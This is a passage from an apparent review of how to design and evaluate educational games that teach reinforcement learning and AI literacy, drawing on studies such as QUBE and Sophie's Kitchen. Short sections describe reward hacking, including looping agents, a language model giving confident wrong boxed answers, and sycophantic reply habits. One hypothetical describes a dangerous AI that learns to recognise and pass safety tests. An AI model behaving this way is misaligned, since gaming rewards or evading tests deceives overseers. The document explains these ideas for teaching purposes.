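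*Exploring Relationships Between Temporal Patterns of Affect and Student Learning* (Botelho, Adjei and colleagues, 2022) sorted 3,065 online assignments by 867 students into five emotional patterns. In the group that did worst on a later test, highly frustrated students were twice as likely as the others to answer correctly. Botelho and colleagues suggest that frustration is a sign that a struggling student is still trying. If so, persistence explains the better scores, and making players more frustrated wouldn't help them. Boredom was associated with worse results in several of the groups.

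How players respond to confusion probably matters more than how long it lasts. *Emotions in Action* (Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues, 2026) studied 122 middle-school students who played Crystal Island, a game about finding the cause of a disease outbreak, for about an hour over two days. Students who responded to confusion or frustration by testing a hypothesis, checking the reading material or organising their findings tended to learn more. Aimless wandering was associated with lower knowledge and motivation. These are correlations, and better-prepared students may simply have known what to do.

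In an earlier study of Crystal Island, which Zambrano and colleagues review, confused students did better if they continued with the scientific tasks, whereas frustrated students did better if they took a break to explore the island. After a failed run, a game about training agents could let the player either compare that run with earlier ones or try a different room and come back later.

### Failing before the explanation

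Productive failure is a teaching method in which students first attempt a problem that needs a concept they haven't learned. They usually fail, and the teacher then explains the concept, building on their attempts. A game is similar if players design a reward function, watch the agent exploit it and only then hear about reward hacking.

*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies of whether students should attempt problems before or after instruction. Students who attempted the problems first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on conceptual understanding and transfer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in that group would do better than about 64% of those who had instruction first. The difference in carrying out procedures was close to zero (−0.03).

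The abstract also gives an estimate of 0.87 after accounting for publication bias. That estimate uses only the statistically significant results, so 0.36 is the better guide for a designer.

However, children in the second to fifth grades did slightly better with instruction first, and so did students learning general skills such as designing an experiment. Nearly three-quarters of the comparisons were in mathematics or physics. A 2025 study by Suriyaarachchi, Denny and Nanayakkara of beginners learning to program in Python, discussed in the newsletter post *productive failure*, describes the method as still in its infancy in computing education.

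Both groups in these comparisons received instruction, and only the order differed, so the results support delaying an explanation but not omitting it. The advantage of delaying was larger when teachers built on the students' own solutions, when students worked in groups and when the second phase was a discussion instead of a lecture. A teacher can put several failed reward functions on the board and ask how the agent exploited each one. A single-player game needs to include some of this comparison, perhaps by showing the player's rewards beside a set that works.

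Failure also needs to be quick. A player who loses a two-minute level can try several ideas before seeing the explanation, but one who loses after 40 minutes may never start again.

### Making the subject part of the play

Designers sometimes try to make a subject attractive by placing it between stretches of an unrelated game. In *Motivating children to learn effectively*, Habgood and Ainsworth (2011) tested the alternative of building the subject into the play itself, which they call intrinsic integration. They used Zombie Division, a mathematics game for children aged 7 to 11. In the integrated version, the player fights skeletons with numbers on their chests and defeats each one by choosing a number that divides the skeleton's number exactly. In the "extrinsic" version, the fighting involves no mathematics and the division questions come between levels. A control version has no mathematics.

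In the first study, 58 children played one of the three versions for two hours with support from their teacher, and those with the integrated version learned more. In the second, 16 children chose freely between the integrated and extrinsic versions and spent seven times as long on the integrated one. Habgood's thesis, *The Effective Integration of Digital Games*, also found the integrated version better for learning and motivation.

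This comparison is useful to designers because the versions differed mainly in where the mathematics was. But it was small, and the game's designer helped to test the game. A division problem also has a right answer that the child sees immediately, which is much harder to arrange in reinforcement learning.

The game could apply the idea directly by making prediction the main move. Before each training run, the player could bet points on whether the agent will take the loop or the exit. A player who bets wrong loses points and sees that they misunderstood something about rewards. If the game does ten runs at a time, the player could bet on how many agents will loop, so that one lucky agent doesn't decide the result.

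Making the concept part of the gameplay won't by itself keep people playing. Setting rewards is the central activity in ArtBot, but far fewer players tried its later levels than its first.

### Fun first or accuracy first

Putting fun first makes the most sense when people can leave at any moment and have no prior interest in the subject. Nick, for example, made The Choice Before Us for friends and relatives of people who already worry about AI. If 1,000 such people start a demanding game and 1% finish it, that is ten people. If the game were simpler and 20% finished, 200 people would, and it could teach more in total even if each person learned only a tenth as much.

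This argument fails if the simplification removes the subject. If a game about racing to build AI lets players be both fast and careful, all 200 finish it without facing the choice it was meant to teach. For the general public, it is better to reduce the settings, playing time and reading, but keep one real conflict.

Accuracy should come first for students who will write reward functions and for professionals who may use the game to think about real decisions. They have a reason to put up with some tedium, and a teacher or facilitator can help when they get stuck. Mistakes also do more harm here, because people build later work on what they learned. Reddig and colleagues' students did best with activities whose rules closely matched the mathematics. Students who can't leave a class can still get bored, and may then look for ways to finish without learning.

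Games for children in the second to fifth grades can explain more at the start and leave a smaller problem to discover, because children in those grades did slightly better with instruction first.

Some volunteers also want a demanding game. Project Basilisk's maker found that visitors from certain websites got much further than other visitors, apparently because they were used to unusual games. A designer with a difficult game may do better to find such an audience than to simplify the game for everyone.

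A game can also offer two modes. Project Basilisk launched with a guided mode and a narrative mode. One player who had chosen the narrative mode found no way to switch without erasing all progress, and suspected that most players had forgotten there was a choice. At the end of March, the maker added a menu for switching modes. Switching restarts the current run but keeps the player's achievements.

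## Simplifying the model without teaching mistakes

Games about learning algorithms leave out most of what a real system does, and players guess the rest. The clearest record of these guesses comes from a study of QUBE, a browser tool that teaches Q-learning to designers of games, animation and other digital media. In *A Game-Based Approach for Helping Designers Learn Machine Learning Concepts*, Myers, Xie and Zhu (2020) watched 21 designers with no formal machine learning training use the tool.

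### What 21 designers learned from QUBE

The player draws a maze on a 10×10 grid, adding walls and ghosts that kill the agent. A Q-learning agent then runs through the maze repeatedly until it settles on a route. The player can change five settings: the reward for reaching the goal, the punishment for hitting a ghost, how far the ghosts move, the learning rate and the discount factor. A short sentence explains the current value of each. One view of the maze shows the agent's four estimates in every square, with blue arrows along the most likely path.

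After a tutorial, the participants designed two mazes however they liked while thinking aloud. They also wrote definitions before and after the session, which three researchers graded from 0 to 4. The average score for defining machine learning rose from 1.61 to 2.26, and the average for Q-learning rose from 0 to 2.08. A definition scored 2 if it was almost correct but included a mistake. The study had no comparison group, so the gains may be due as much to the tutorial as to the mazes.

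Myers and colleagues found that being able to define the settings didn't help participants use them. Most wanted a fast agent or a challenging maze, but they often didn't know which setting would produce one, and some picked the middle value. Five never changed the settings after the tutorial. The researchers also counted several kinds of mistake.

| Problem | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood training or when to reset the agent | 12 of 21 participants |
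| Found the ranges of the settings confusing | 16 of 21 participants |
| Gave the agent or the ghosts human traits | 11 of 21 participants |
| Defined a term too narrowly because of the maze | 17 of 147 definitions |

The 12% figure may understate the problem. Each participant defined seven terms, but five were settings in the game, for which an answer about mazes is natural. If all 17 narrow answers were among the 42 definitions of machine learning and Q-learning, the share would be 40%.

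The tool probably caused some of the confusion. It presents the ghosts' range of movement as a setting of Q-learning, although that range is part of the maze. Myers and colleagues point out that no participant tried to design an agent that valued exploration over speed. This is unsurprising, since the amount of exploration is part of the algorithm but players can't set it directly.

### The ghost that was no longer there

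Some participants changed the maze without resetting the agent, then couldn't understand why it behaved as before. If they removed a ghost, for example, the agent still avoided the place where the ghost had been.

Suppose the agent stands at a junction. A ghost occupies the square straight ahead, and the goal is just beyond it. A detour reaches the goal in six moves. The goal is worth 10 and the ghost −10, the learning rate is 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9. Three collisions lower the estimate for going straight ahead from 0 to −5, then −7.5, then −8.75. The agent has also learned the detour, which is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.90.

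The player now deletes the ghost. The numbers in the table stay the same, because Q-learning updates the estimate for a move only after the agent makes that move. The agent still takes the detour, which is valued at 5.90, while going straight ahead is valued at −8.75. It can detect that the ghost is gone only when a random move takes it straight ahead. If it continues to the goal each time this happens, the estimate for going straight ahead recovers as follows.

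| Random visits to the ghost's old square | Estimate for going straight ahead |
|---|---|
| 0 | −8.75 |
| 1 | −4.38 |
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 3.41 |
| 4 | 5.64 |
| 5 | 7.04 |

The agent prefers the short route only after it has gone straight ahead five times. If it explores on 10% of its moves and chooses among four directions, it goes straight ahead at random about once in 40 visits to the junction, so it needs about 200 visits to do so five times. Resetting the agent erases the −8.75, and both routes start again from zero.

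One participant, whose ghosts could no longer move, thought the agent stayed away because "I had it set to learn from his past mistakes". The past collisions are the cause, but the learning rate doesn't preserve their effect. Even with a learning rate of 1, the agent would keep its old estimate until it tried the move again, although the estimate would then need only two visits to recover.

A game can prevent the confusion by letting the player choose, after each edit to the maze, whether to keep or erase what the agent has learned. If the player keeps it, the game can shade the estimates that date from the old maze and remove the shading from each one as the agent updates it. Resetting the agent automatically after every edit would also prevent the confusion, but players would miss a useful lesson about what information the agent can and can't access.

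### Exploration that looks like stupidity

People attribute human traits to learning agents even when they have no face or story. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave 34 people a simple introduction to RL and showed them videos of a simulated cleaning robot and a robot arm at three stages of training. In 816 answers, the participants described the robots' goals, knowledge, decisions and ways of learning, but mentioned machine learning or RL only eight times. In earlier interviews, people thought an agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward function didn't include safety.

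The questions encouraged such answers. The interviewers asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", and the later questionnaire included a question about what goals the robot had. People's ratings of how much the robots had learned did rise as the robots improved, so their impressions had some value.

*Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) reexamined these answers and found a more harmful misunderstanding. Observers often mistook exploration for aimless behavior and concluded that the agent wasn't learning at all. But an agent may learn most when it appears to fail. The collisions at the junction produced large corrections, whereas an agent that repeats a perfect route learns almost nothing.

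One proposed signal is meant to show viewers when an agent is learning. It takes the last five differences between the agent's old and new estimates, ignores their signs, and averages them. If an agent hits a −10 ghost for the first time after four uneventful moves, the signal is 10 ÷ 5 = 2, the same as when it first reaches a +10 goal. The signal tracked learning in simulations, but nobody has tested whether it helps people understand.

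A teaching game could use this signal, but it probably shouldn't use the proposed name, "Insight", or present the signal as an "Aha!" moment. Either might replace players' belief that the agent is learning nothing with the belief that it has sudden realisations. A plain meter labelled "size of recent corrections" would avoid this.

### Rewards as praise and instructions

Players who hand out rewards often use them to communicate with the agent. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) describes Sophie's Kitchen, a game in which 18 people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake. They could send the robot a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and click on an object to show what the reward was about. The robot used Q-learning and treated every reward as a judgement of the whole situation, whatever the player had clicked on.

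Fifteen players rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, which the robot had not yet used. They meant "pick this up", but Q-learning can't use a reward for an action that hasn't happened. On average, 69.8% of players' rewards were positive, and most players favoured positive rewards even early in training, when the robot was doing badly. Some believed it would learn better from encouragement. Others may have stopped punishing it because it didn't visibly react.

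Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people use rewards to communicate or to reinforce behaviour. Participants taught virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without walking through a garden. If a reward is a message, a biscuit for a step along the path means that the step was right, whereas an algorithm that maximises reward treats the biscuit as something to collect as often as possible.

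Suppose the dog stands next to the door. Entering earns a biscuit worth 1 and ends the lesson. The owner also says "Good dog!", worth 0.5, whenever the dog steps towards the house, and does nothing when it steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping back and forth forever is worth 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.37, so the dog never goes in. A scolding worth −0.5 for each step away would break this loop, because after discounting the dog would lose slightly more than it gained on every round trip. But if the owner praises every step that stays on the path, in either direction, pacing is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.

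Real teachers make both mistakes. In the first experiment, 39 people each reacted to 24 separate moves, and 36 of them created at least one loop that a reward-maximising dog could exploit. The largest group, 16 people, tended to reward any step onto the path, even one away from the house. Another 15 rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, which still allows longer loops. A six-step circuit up the path and back through the garden earned the dog an average net reward of 1.20 across all participants.

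People didn't correct this when they saw the result. In a later experiment, 180 people each trained one of six learners over ten short "days". They taught the whole task to learners that treated rewards as clues to the right action. The reward-maximising learners mostly stayed on the path without entering the house, and participants praised them just as much. A simulated teacher that gave rewards only for entering the house could train all six, so the problem was the pattern of rewards people gave rather than the algorithms.

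Yet 17 of the 18 players of Sophie's Kitchen successfully trained a Q-learning agent. The two results don't conflict, because these players had a different task and could train for as long as they liked. Rewards given by hand can work, but designers shouldn't count on them.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the same problem in reward functions that a program learns from human feedback.

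Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) suggest changing the learner to suit its teachers. They would give people a separate way to guide the agent, make its behaviour easier to read and have it respond visibly to errors. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* gives the example of an agent that looks at the object it is about to use. Showing the agent's next move is a good idea in a game about RL, but an agent that understands praise as a message would hide what players need to learn. It is better to let the agent loop and then display the total reward for one circuit.

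### A visible table in place of a neural network

A table of estimates preserves the central idea of Q-learning. Players can see a number change after a move and watch values spread back from the goal. Ten QUBE participants described how the table shaped their understanding.

Like the matchboxes, though, it can give the false impression that every AI keeps a separate, readable entry for each situation. A neural network uses shared numbers instead, so correcting one estimate also changes others. Suppose a program uses a very simple formula that estimates the value of a square as b times its column number. When b is 1, the estimates for columns 1 to 5 are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a bad experience in column 4 lowers b to 0.5, that column's estimate falls from 4 to 2, but all the others are halved too. In a table, the same experience would change only the estimate for column 4.

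A game can dispel the belief by letting players train a second agent that uses such a formula in the same maze, then look for a square whose estimate changed even though the agent had never been there. This change also shows why networks are useful, since the agent can make a reasonable guess about a new square, and why they are harder to correct.

Showing people the estimates doesn't by itself make them better at training an agent. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 749 people trained virtual dogs to go home from any of four tiles. Everyone saw the dog's table of estimates, but only half could preview how a reward would change it. The preview didn't significantly raise the success rate, though it slightly reduced the number of steps in successful training. People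 need a task that makes them use the numbers, such as predicting which estimate will change next.

The discount factor mattered more. Participants succeeded with about half of the Q-learning dogs that ignored future rewards (γ = 0) but fewer than a quarter of those with γ = 0.9. A first level could therefore set γ to 0, as long as a later level raises it. Otherwise players will learn to control the next move but never encounter delayed reward, which is the main reason to use Q-learning.

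Chuang and colleagues' results also complicate the advice to build learners that read rewards as messages, because such learners succeeded only 26% to 33% of the time in their study. The dogs started beside the door, so a teacher had to send them away from it and later reverse the instruction. The learners added up or averaged all their past feedback, which probably made the reversal difficult.

### One maze in place of all reinforcement learning

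A maze shows states, actions and delayed rewards all at once, but it also makes them look like places, steps and destinations. After using QUBE, one participant defined Q-learning as "a grid-based path-finding algorithm". Players may also conclude that the best agent is always the fastest, since 15 of the 21 made speed a goal.

The obvious fix is to add a second setting without a map, such as baking a cake, as in Sophie's Kitchen. The state is what the robot holds, where the objects are and what is in the bowl, and an action can be stirring or picking up a spoon. The game should keep the same display of estimates and the same update formula, so that players can see what the two settings share.

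Changing the setting also makes some bad analogies easier to spot. A long route through a maze wastes time, but a cake recipe can need all its steps. Myers and colleagues recommend teaching each setting through a design goal instead of a definition. In the kitchen, the goal might be an agent that mixes the batter before using the oven, even though going to the oven first would be quicker.

### Reward as something the agent "wants"

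Saying that an agent "wants" a reward is convenient shorthand that often predicts its behaviour correctly. For example, if reaching the goal earns more reward than collecting a coin, a well-trained agent will usually skip the coin when it can't have both. Banning the word would make a game harder to follow for little benefit.

But the word "reward" also makes people think of motivation. One QUBE participant made the goal reward high to get the agent "really excited", and others preferred rewards because nobody likes punishment. Players can test the first idea by multiplying every reward and punishment by ten and training a new agent. As with the reward for the coin, the larger numbers don't change the best route, which depends on how the rewards compare with one another. A punishment is a negative number in the same formula.

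Saying that the agent "wants" something also hides who chose the goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that the preferences behind a reward often belong to a designer who wants a separate agent to pursue them. The screen could show the designer's purpose in words next to the reward function in numbers. In the level with a loop and an exit, players would then see that the agent has no access to the words.

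Myers and colleagues worry that giving the agent a personality would make players overestimate it further. That is plausible, but they didn't compare versions with and without a character, and QUBE's agent already had very little personality. Some participants still suspected hidden influences on its decisions after the tutorial had covered every setting. Such suspicion can be reasonable. Teachable Machine, a popular tool for training classifiers, starts from a model that has already learned from other images, and doesn't disclose this to users. Game designers should therefore tell players early on whether anything besides the settings affects the agent.

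A short discussion afterwards can address any remaining misconceptions. A teacher might ask the class to restate a participant's remark, such as "He probably wants to get to the end pretty quickly", using only estimates and rewards. One answer is that the discount factor makes an earlier reward worth more. If nobody can restate a remark this way, it probably describes something the program doesn't have.

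### Alignment as a bar that fills

An alignment score that players pay to raise preserves the conflict between speed and safety in the laboratory games. But it also implies that alignment is measurable, that more spending always improves it, and that a system with the maximum score is safe.

A game can keep the spending but show players test results instead of a score. Suppose one new AI in five has a dangerous goal. A safe AI passes the laboratory's test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one passes 60% of the time. Of 100 new AIs, 76 are safe and pass, while 12 are dangerous and pass. A pass therefore lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 14%, whereas a full score bar suggests that the AI is certainly safe.

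Buying the same test again shouldn't automatically help, because a dangerous system that has learned to recognise the test will pass it every time. Players would have to choose between repeating the test, buying a different one and delaying the release. At the end, the game should reveal whether the system was safe and let players replay the decision with different odds.

### From the maze to a language-model agent

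Several lessons from small mazes carry over to today's language-model agents. One is that training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, starting with the easiest. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded both for correct answers and for putting answers in a box. The problems were too hard for it, so it learned to give confident, boxed, wrong answers, much like a maze agent that collects bonuses because it can't yet find the exit.

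Reinforcement learning also depends on exploration. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tests models on text puzzles in which the usual tool for an obstacle may stop working. Training can teach a model to switch tools only if the model sometimes tries the other tool and succeeds. Suppose the other tool works 80% of the time and the model makes eight attempts at each of 100 puzzles. If it tries that tool in 5% of attempts, about 28 puzzles will produce a success to learn from. If it does so in 0.1% of attempts, fewer than one will.

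Unlike a language model, QUBE's agent starts with an empty table and tries moves at random. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text when this kind of training begins, so some actions are likely from the start and others almost never occur. A maze could imitate this by starting the agent with a table from another maze, as in the example of the deleted ghost.

If someone tells a language model that a corridor is now clear, it can act on the message at once, without having to rediscover the change by trial and error or update the weights it learned in training. Starting a new conversation removes the message but, unlike pressing QUBE's reset button, doesn't undo the training.

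The difference between praise and reward also needs more care. When a user types "good, but make it shorter", the model can treat the words as an instruction. Treating feedback as communication, which was a mistake with the dogs, would be correct here. During training, however, the model is still optimized to increase a preference score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists habits that needed penalties in one model's supportive replies, including elaborately restating what the person had just said and offering unrequested reassurance. The penalties appeared one after another during training, at steps 117 and 167 for these two.

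Finally, players shouldn't generalize from the maze agent, which can't plan, to all AI. QUBE's agent has at most 400 estimates, four for each square, and players can inspect them all. A language-model agent can write out a plan, follow instructions and revise its approach during a task. Whether it "wants" anything is a harder question that players can't answer by studying a maze agent.

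## Testing whether players learned

A player can enjoy a game, finish it and still believe that an exploring agent is stupid or that a full alignment bar means an AI is safe. The designer has to test players to find out what they learned. Some weaknesses in the existing studies would have been easy to avoid. The following steps would suit a small game such as the level with a loop and an exit.

1. State the claim as something players will be able to do. "Players understand reward hacking" is too vague to test. "Players can predict what a new agent will do with a given reward function, and explain why" is specific enough.
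2. Write questions that the game doesn't answer outright. If a message in the game explains that the agent circles because the bonus keeps coming back, asking why it circled only tests whether players read the message.
3. Test players before they play, using two versions of the questions. Half the players get version A before and version B afterwards, and the other half get them in the opposite order.
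4. Randomly assign some people to the same content in another form. For the loop level, this could be a page with the same maps, rewards and explanations, which people study for as long as the others play.
5. Include at least one transfer question, about a situation that the game did not contain.
6. Test everyone again a few weeks later with new questions, and report how many people came back.

The later cases in the explorables experiment may have been easier or harder than the earlier ones. Using two versions in both orders solves this problem. Suppose version B is easier, so people score 10 points higher on it, and nobody learns anything. Players who take A first seem to gain 10 points and those who take B first seem to lose 10, so the average change is zero. A pretest can also teach people what to look for, but the comparison group takes it too.

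Whether a game appears to teach better than another method can depend on which method it is compared with. *A Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Serious Games* (Wouters, van Nimwegen and colleagues, 2013) combined studies that compared learning games with other teaching of the same content. It reports differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person. In one of the studies, by Ricci and colleagues (1996), players scored 1.28 standard deviations higher on the first test than people who had read a text, but 0.27 lower than people who had worked through a test. On a later test, players scored higher than both groups, by 0.47 and 0.32 respectively. These figures are rough because each comparison had only about 30 people.

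### What each measure shows

Enjoyment ratings show whether people might play again or recommend the game. Playing time doesn't distinguish players who are absorbed from players who are stuck. In AI Odyssey, the family board game, one family's first session took an hour and a half and their second about an hour, with almost the same number of turns. Ding attributes most of the difference to questions about the rules, which fell from 51 to 3. The family spent less effort on strategy in the longer first session.

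Self-rated knowledge measures confidence, and people can become more confident without learning anything. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* that it is nevertheless the usual measure in this field. Self-ratings are more useful alongside a test, because the two together show how accurately people judge their own knowledge. In an experiment with 101 people, described in *Building Metaknowledge in AI Literacy*, Pinski, Haas and Benlian (2024) found that a gamified lesson increased both AI literacy and people's knowledge of their own AI literacy, compared with a text-based lesson. Game designers can measure this self-knowledge by asking players how sure they are of each answer, which distinguishes wrong guesses from confident mistakes, the more serious problem.

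Asking people to define terms tests their vocabulary, but not whether they can apply it. The designers who used QUBE could define its settings but could not use them. Bogart and colleagues found a similar gap in a US Navy robotics course. After training, people did better on practical tasks, such as choosing and labelling training data, but their overall scores on a general test of AI literacy did not improve. That test included questions such as which of four research fields is a subfield of AI.

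Another set of questions described situations at work. In one, a model predicts failures in aircraft landing gear, but many of the engineers' reports used to check it say only "mechanical issue". The trainee has to recognise that inconsistent labels may prevent the model from learning useful patterns. Scores on these questions were closely related to performance on some of the practical tasks. This supports asking players about cases instead of terms, but the result needs repeating because only 13 trainees took the revised course and the designers based the questions on the same themes as the training.

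Bogart and colleagues also removed 17 questions from the general test because they thought them esoteric, outdated or off topic. One was based on the assumption that a person could expose an AI by making ironic remarks, which current systems understand quite well. They later excluded three more questions from the analysis because the answers marked as correct weren't clearly correct. A designer who borrows an existing AI test should first have someone with current knowledge of AI answer it.

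Predictions show whether players can apply an idea to a particular case. But if the only choices are "loop" and "exit", players who guess will be right about half the time, so players should also give a reason.

Measuring behaviour comes closest to what most teachers care about. LLMimic's evaluation recorded whether people gave in to a persuasive chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy* (Pinski, 2024) reports an experiment in which people classified images and could delegate some of the work to an AI. Those who had received AI literacy training delegated better and did better at the task. But it is hard to tell why behaviour changed, since a person may resist a chatbot out of general suspicion. A game about reward hacking could test behaviour by having players write a reward function for a new level, then training ten agents with it and counting how many achieve the stated purpose.

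### A question about reward hacking

This question would suit players of the loop-and-exit level:

> A robot works in a library. A trolley holds 20 returned books, and the library wants them all back on the shelves by the end of the robot's shift, which lasts 200 moves. The robot gets 1 point each time it puts a book in its correct place. There are no other rewards or penalties. Fetching a book from the trolley and shelving it takes 10 moves. Taking a book off a shelf and putting it back takes 2 moves. The robot has practised long enough to have tried everything it can do. What will it do, and why?

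A robot that empties the trolley earns 20 points, while one that spends the shift repeatedly taking a book off the shelf and putting it back earns 100. The points for reshelving also come sooner, so the answer is the same whether or not the player assumes that later points count for less.

| Mark | What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Predicts the intended behaviour, or makes no prediction | "It will put the books away because that is its job." |
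| 1 | Predicts that something will go wrong, but gives no reason based on the reward | "It will mess up the books because robots can't be trusted." |
| 2 | Predicts a way to earn points without doing the job | "It will keep taking a book out and putting it back to get points." |
| 3 | Also explains why this earns more than the intended behaviour | "Putting the same book back earns a point every 2 moves, but a book from the trolley takes 10. Nothing rewards an empty trolley." |

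Some players may find a different loophole, and markers should accept it if it earns more points than emptying the trolley. Two people should mark every answer without knowing which group the player was in or whether the answer came before or after the lesson.

A player who has learned only that AI always cheats will do fairly well on this question, so the test also needs one in which the reward works as intended. For example, the robot could get a point only the first time each book from the trolley reaches its place. It would then shelve all 20 books, and a player who predicts cheating should get no marks.

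The library question is also quite close to the game, because both have a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly. A harder test of transfer could give the robot 20 points if the trolley looks empty on camera at the end of the shift. The robot could then earn the points by tipping the books onto the floor. A player who can also explain this problem has learned more than to look for loops.

### How many players a test needs

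A small study can easily miss a real effect. The usual aim is 80% power at the 5% level, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real and a 5% chance if there is no effect. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power.

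| True difference d | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.3 | 174 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.8 | 25 |

If d is 0.3 and scores follow a bell curve, the average player does better than about 62% of the comparison group. That would be a worthwhile improvement for a short game, but detecting it reliably takes almost 350 people.

An experiment with 50 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. If the true difference is 0.3, the experiment has roughly a one in three chance of finding it. If it does find it, the result will exaggerate the effect, because a difference has to reach about 0.39 to be significant. The positive result from Pinski and colleagues is encouraging, but their experiment was about this size, so the true advantage may be smaller than the one they measured.

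A pretest can reduce the number of people needed. If scores before and after the lesson have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the pretest score multiplies the required sample by 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so 174 people per group becomes about 111.

Assigning whole classes to groups multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, because pupils in one class share a teacher and tend to have similar scores. Here m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With classes of 25 and ρ = 0.1, the multiplier is 3.4, and each group needs about 592 pupils, or 24 classes.

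*Building AI Literacy with Experiential Learning* (Förster, Pitz and colleagues, 2024) shows that studies of this size are possible. It reports a randomised field experiment with 1,346 German high-school students, which tested a hands-on AI lesson rather than a game. The lesson improved students' knowledge of AI but slightly increased their anxiety. The results suggest that it might work better than a classical lesson for students with little affinity for AI.

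The designer should also allow for people who don't return for the last test. If a fifth of them drop out, a group that needs 174 people at the end has to start with about 218. Heavy losses are harder to fix by recruiting more people. *Game‐Based Learning for Asynchronous AI Literacy Course* (2026) evaluated a compulsory course taken by 4,898 first-year undergraduates, but only 311 of them (6%) had valid surveys from both before and after the course, and those students may have been the keenest.

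A designer with one class of 25 can learn a lot by watching where players get stuck and asking them to explain their predictions, but shouldn't use a study that small to decide whether the game teaches better than a worksheet.

### TreasureIsland

TreasureIsland is an online platform that turns ebooks about AI into a game for secondary-school students. In *Fostering students' AI literacy development through educational games* (2024), Ng, Chen and colleagues compared the platform with an ebook that included playful resources. This is a much better comparison than no lesson, because both groups had something to read and something to play with. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning the researchers didn't randomly assign students, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Students took tests before and after, and some joined group interviews.

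TreasureIsland's players improved significantly in everything the researchers measured except the ability to apply, evaluate and create AI. The gains included motivation, career interest and understanding of AI concepts and ethics. The abstract also reports higher self-efficacy (belief in one's own ability) but no increase in confidence in using AI, two findings that are hard to reconcile.

The missing gains matter more to a designer than another rise in motivation would. After using such a platform, a student might define a reward correctly but still score 0 on the library question, which requires applying the idea. Ng and colleagues suggest adding project work and having students study the material before class to help them learn to apply it.

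### AI Odyssey

In AI Odyssey, players are developers at a company called RoboCool, where someone is building an unethical AI. They collect data cards, clean the "messy" ones, train their algorithms and finally try to destroy the rogue AI's data. Ding tested the game with nine people from three families, recruited through friends and relatives. The five children were 11 to 14. Everyone answered the same ten multiple-choice questions before and after playing, and there was no comparison group.

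The number of correct answers rose from 65 to 67 out of 90. Two people gained two points each, two lost one point each, and the other five had the same score. Both people who gained belonged to the family that played twice. Ding suggests the second game helped because the players no longer had to worry about the rules. That is plausible, but this family also played games more often than the others, and its third member played twice without improving.

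The test left little room for improvement. Everyone answered two of the ten questions correctly both times, so those questions couldn't have shown any learning. Trying the questions on a few people outside the study first would probably have revealed this.

The ethics question has a different problem, because players may well have been guessing. Four of the nine got it right before playing. Afterwards, all four got it wrong and two others got it right, so six people had changed their answers. Ding suggests instead that players learned about ethics only by reading cards aloud, whereas collecting data and training an algorithm were part of the play. In the much larger undergraduate course, gains in ethics were also not significant, although TreasureIsland's players did improve in that area.

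### What effect to expect

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, show designers roughly what a good result looks like. Wouters and colleagues found that games had an average advantage over ordinary lessons of 0.29 standard deviations in learning, across 77 comparisons. The advantage was 0.36 on delayed tests, but only 17 comparisons included these, and most were given one to five weeks after the lesson. The average advantage in motivation was 0.26, which was not significant. A game can therefore teach somewhat better than an ordinary lesson without being reliably more motivating.

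The advantage for learning was 0.41 when teachers combined the game with other instruction and 0.20 when they used the game alone. This difference was only just significant (p = .048), but it is consistent with the advice to discuss a game afterwards.

A more recent meta-analysis, summarised by EdCentral, compared digital games and simulations with traditional teaching in studies of school pupils published between 2015 and 2020. The average effect was 0.54 for learning overall and 0.32 for motivation and related feelings. *A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education* reports a larger effect on motivation, 0.654, from 41 results. But those results varied enormously and came from gamified lessons, so the average is a poor predictor of any one game's effect.

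For AI teaching, *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026) reports an average effect of 0.892, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.548 to 1.236. It combines 57 results from only 16 articles and covers AI classes in general, not just games. A designer planning a comparison with a good text lesson would recruit about 20 people per group based on this figure, but 187 per group based on the 0.29 from Wouters and colleagues. The smaller effect is the safer assumption because a comparison group that studies the same content will learn too.

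Published averages may also be too high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Wouters and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain their own result. However, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* examined 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses in a neighbouring field, AI tools in education, and found strong evidence of severe publication bias.

### The main studies compared

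A dash in this table means that the reported results include no comparison group or no later test.

| Game or lesson | Sample | Comparison group | Outcome | Delay before last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtBot | 2,222 logged users; 165 people surveyed | — | Play records and opinions | — |
| ARtonomous | 15 children | — | Spoken explanations and answers about robot problems | — |
| Jumpy | 102 pupils | Other computing workshops | Self-rated familiarity with terms | — |
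| QUBE | 21 designers | — | Graded definitions | — |
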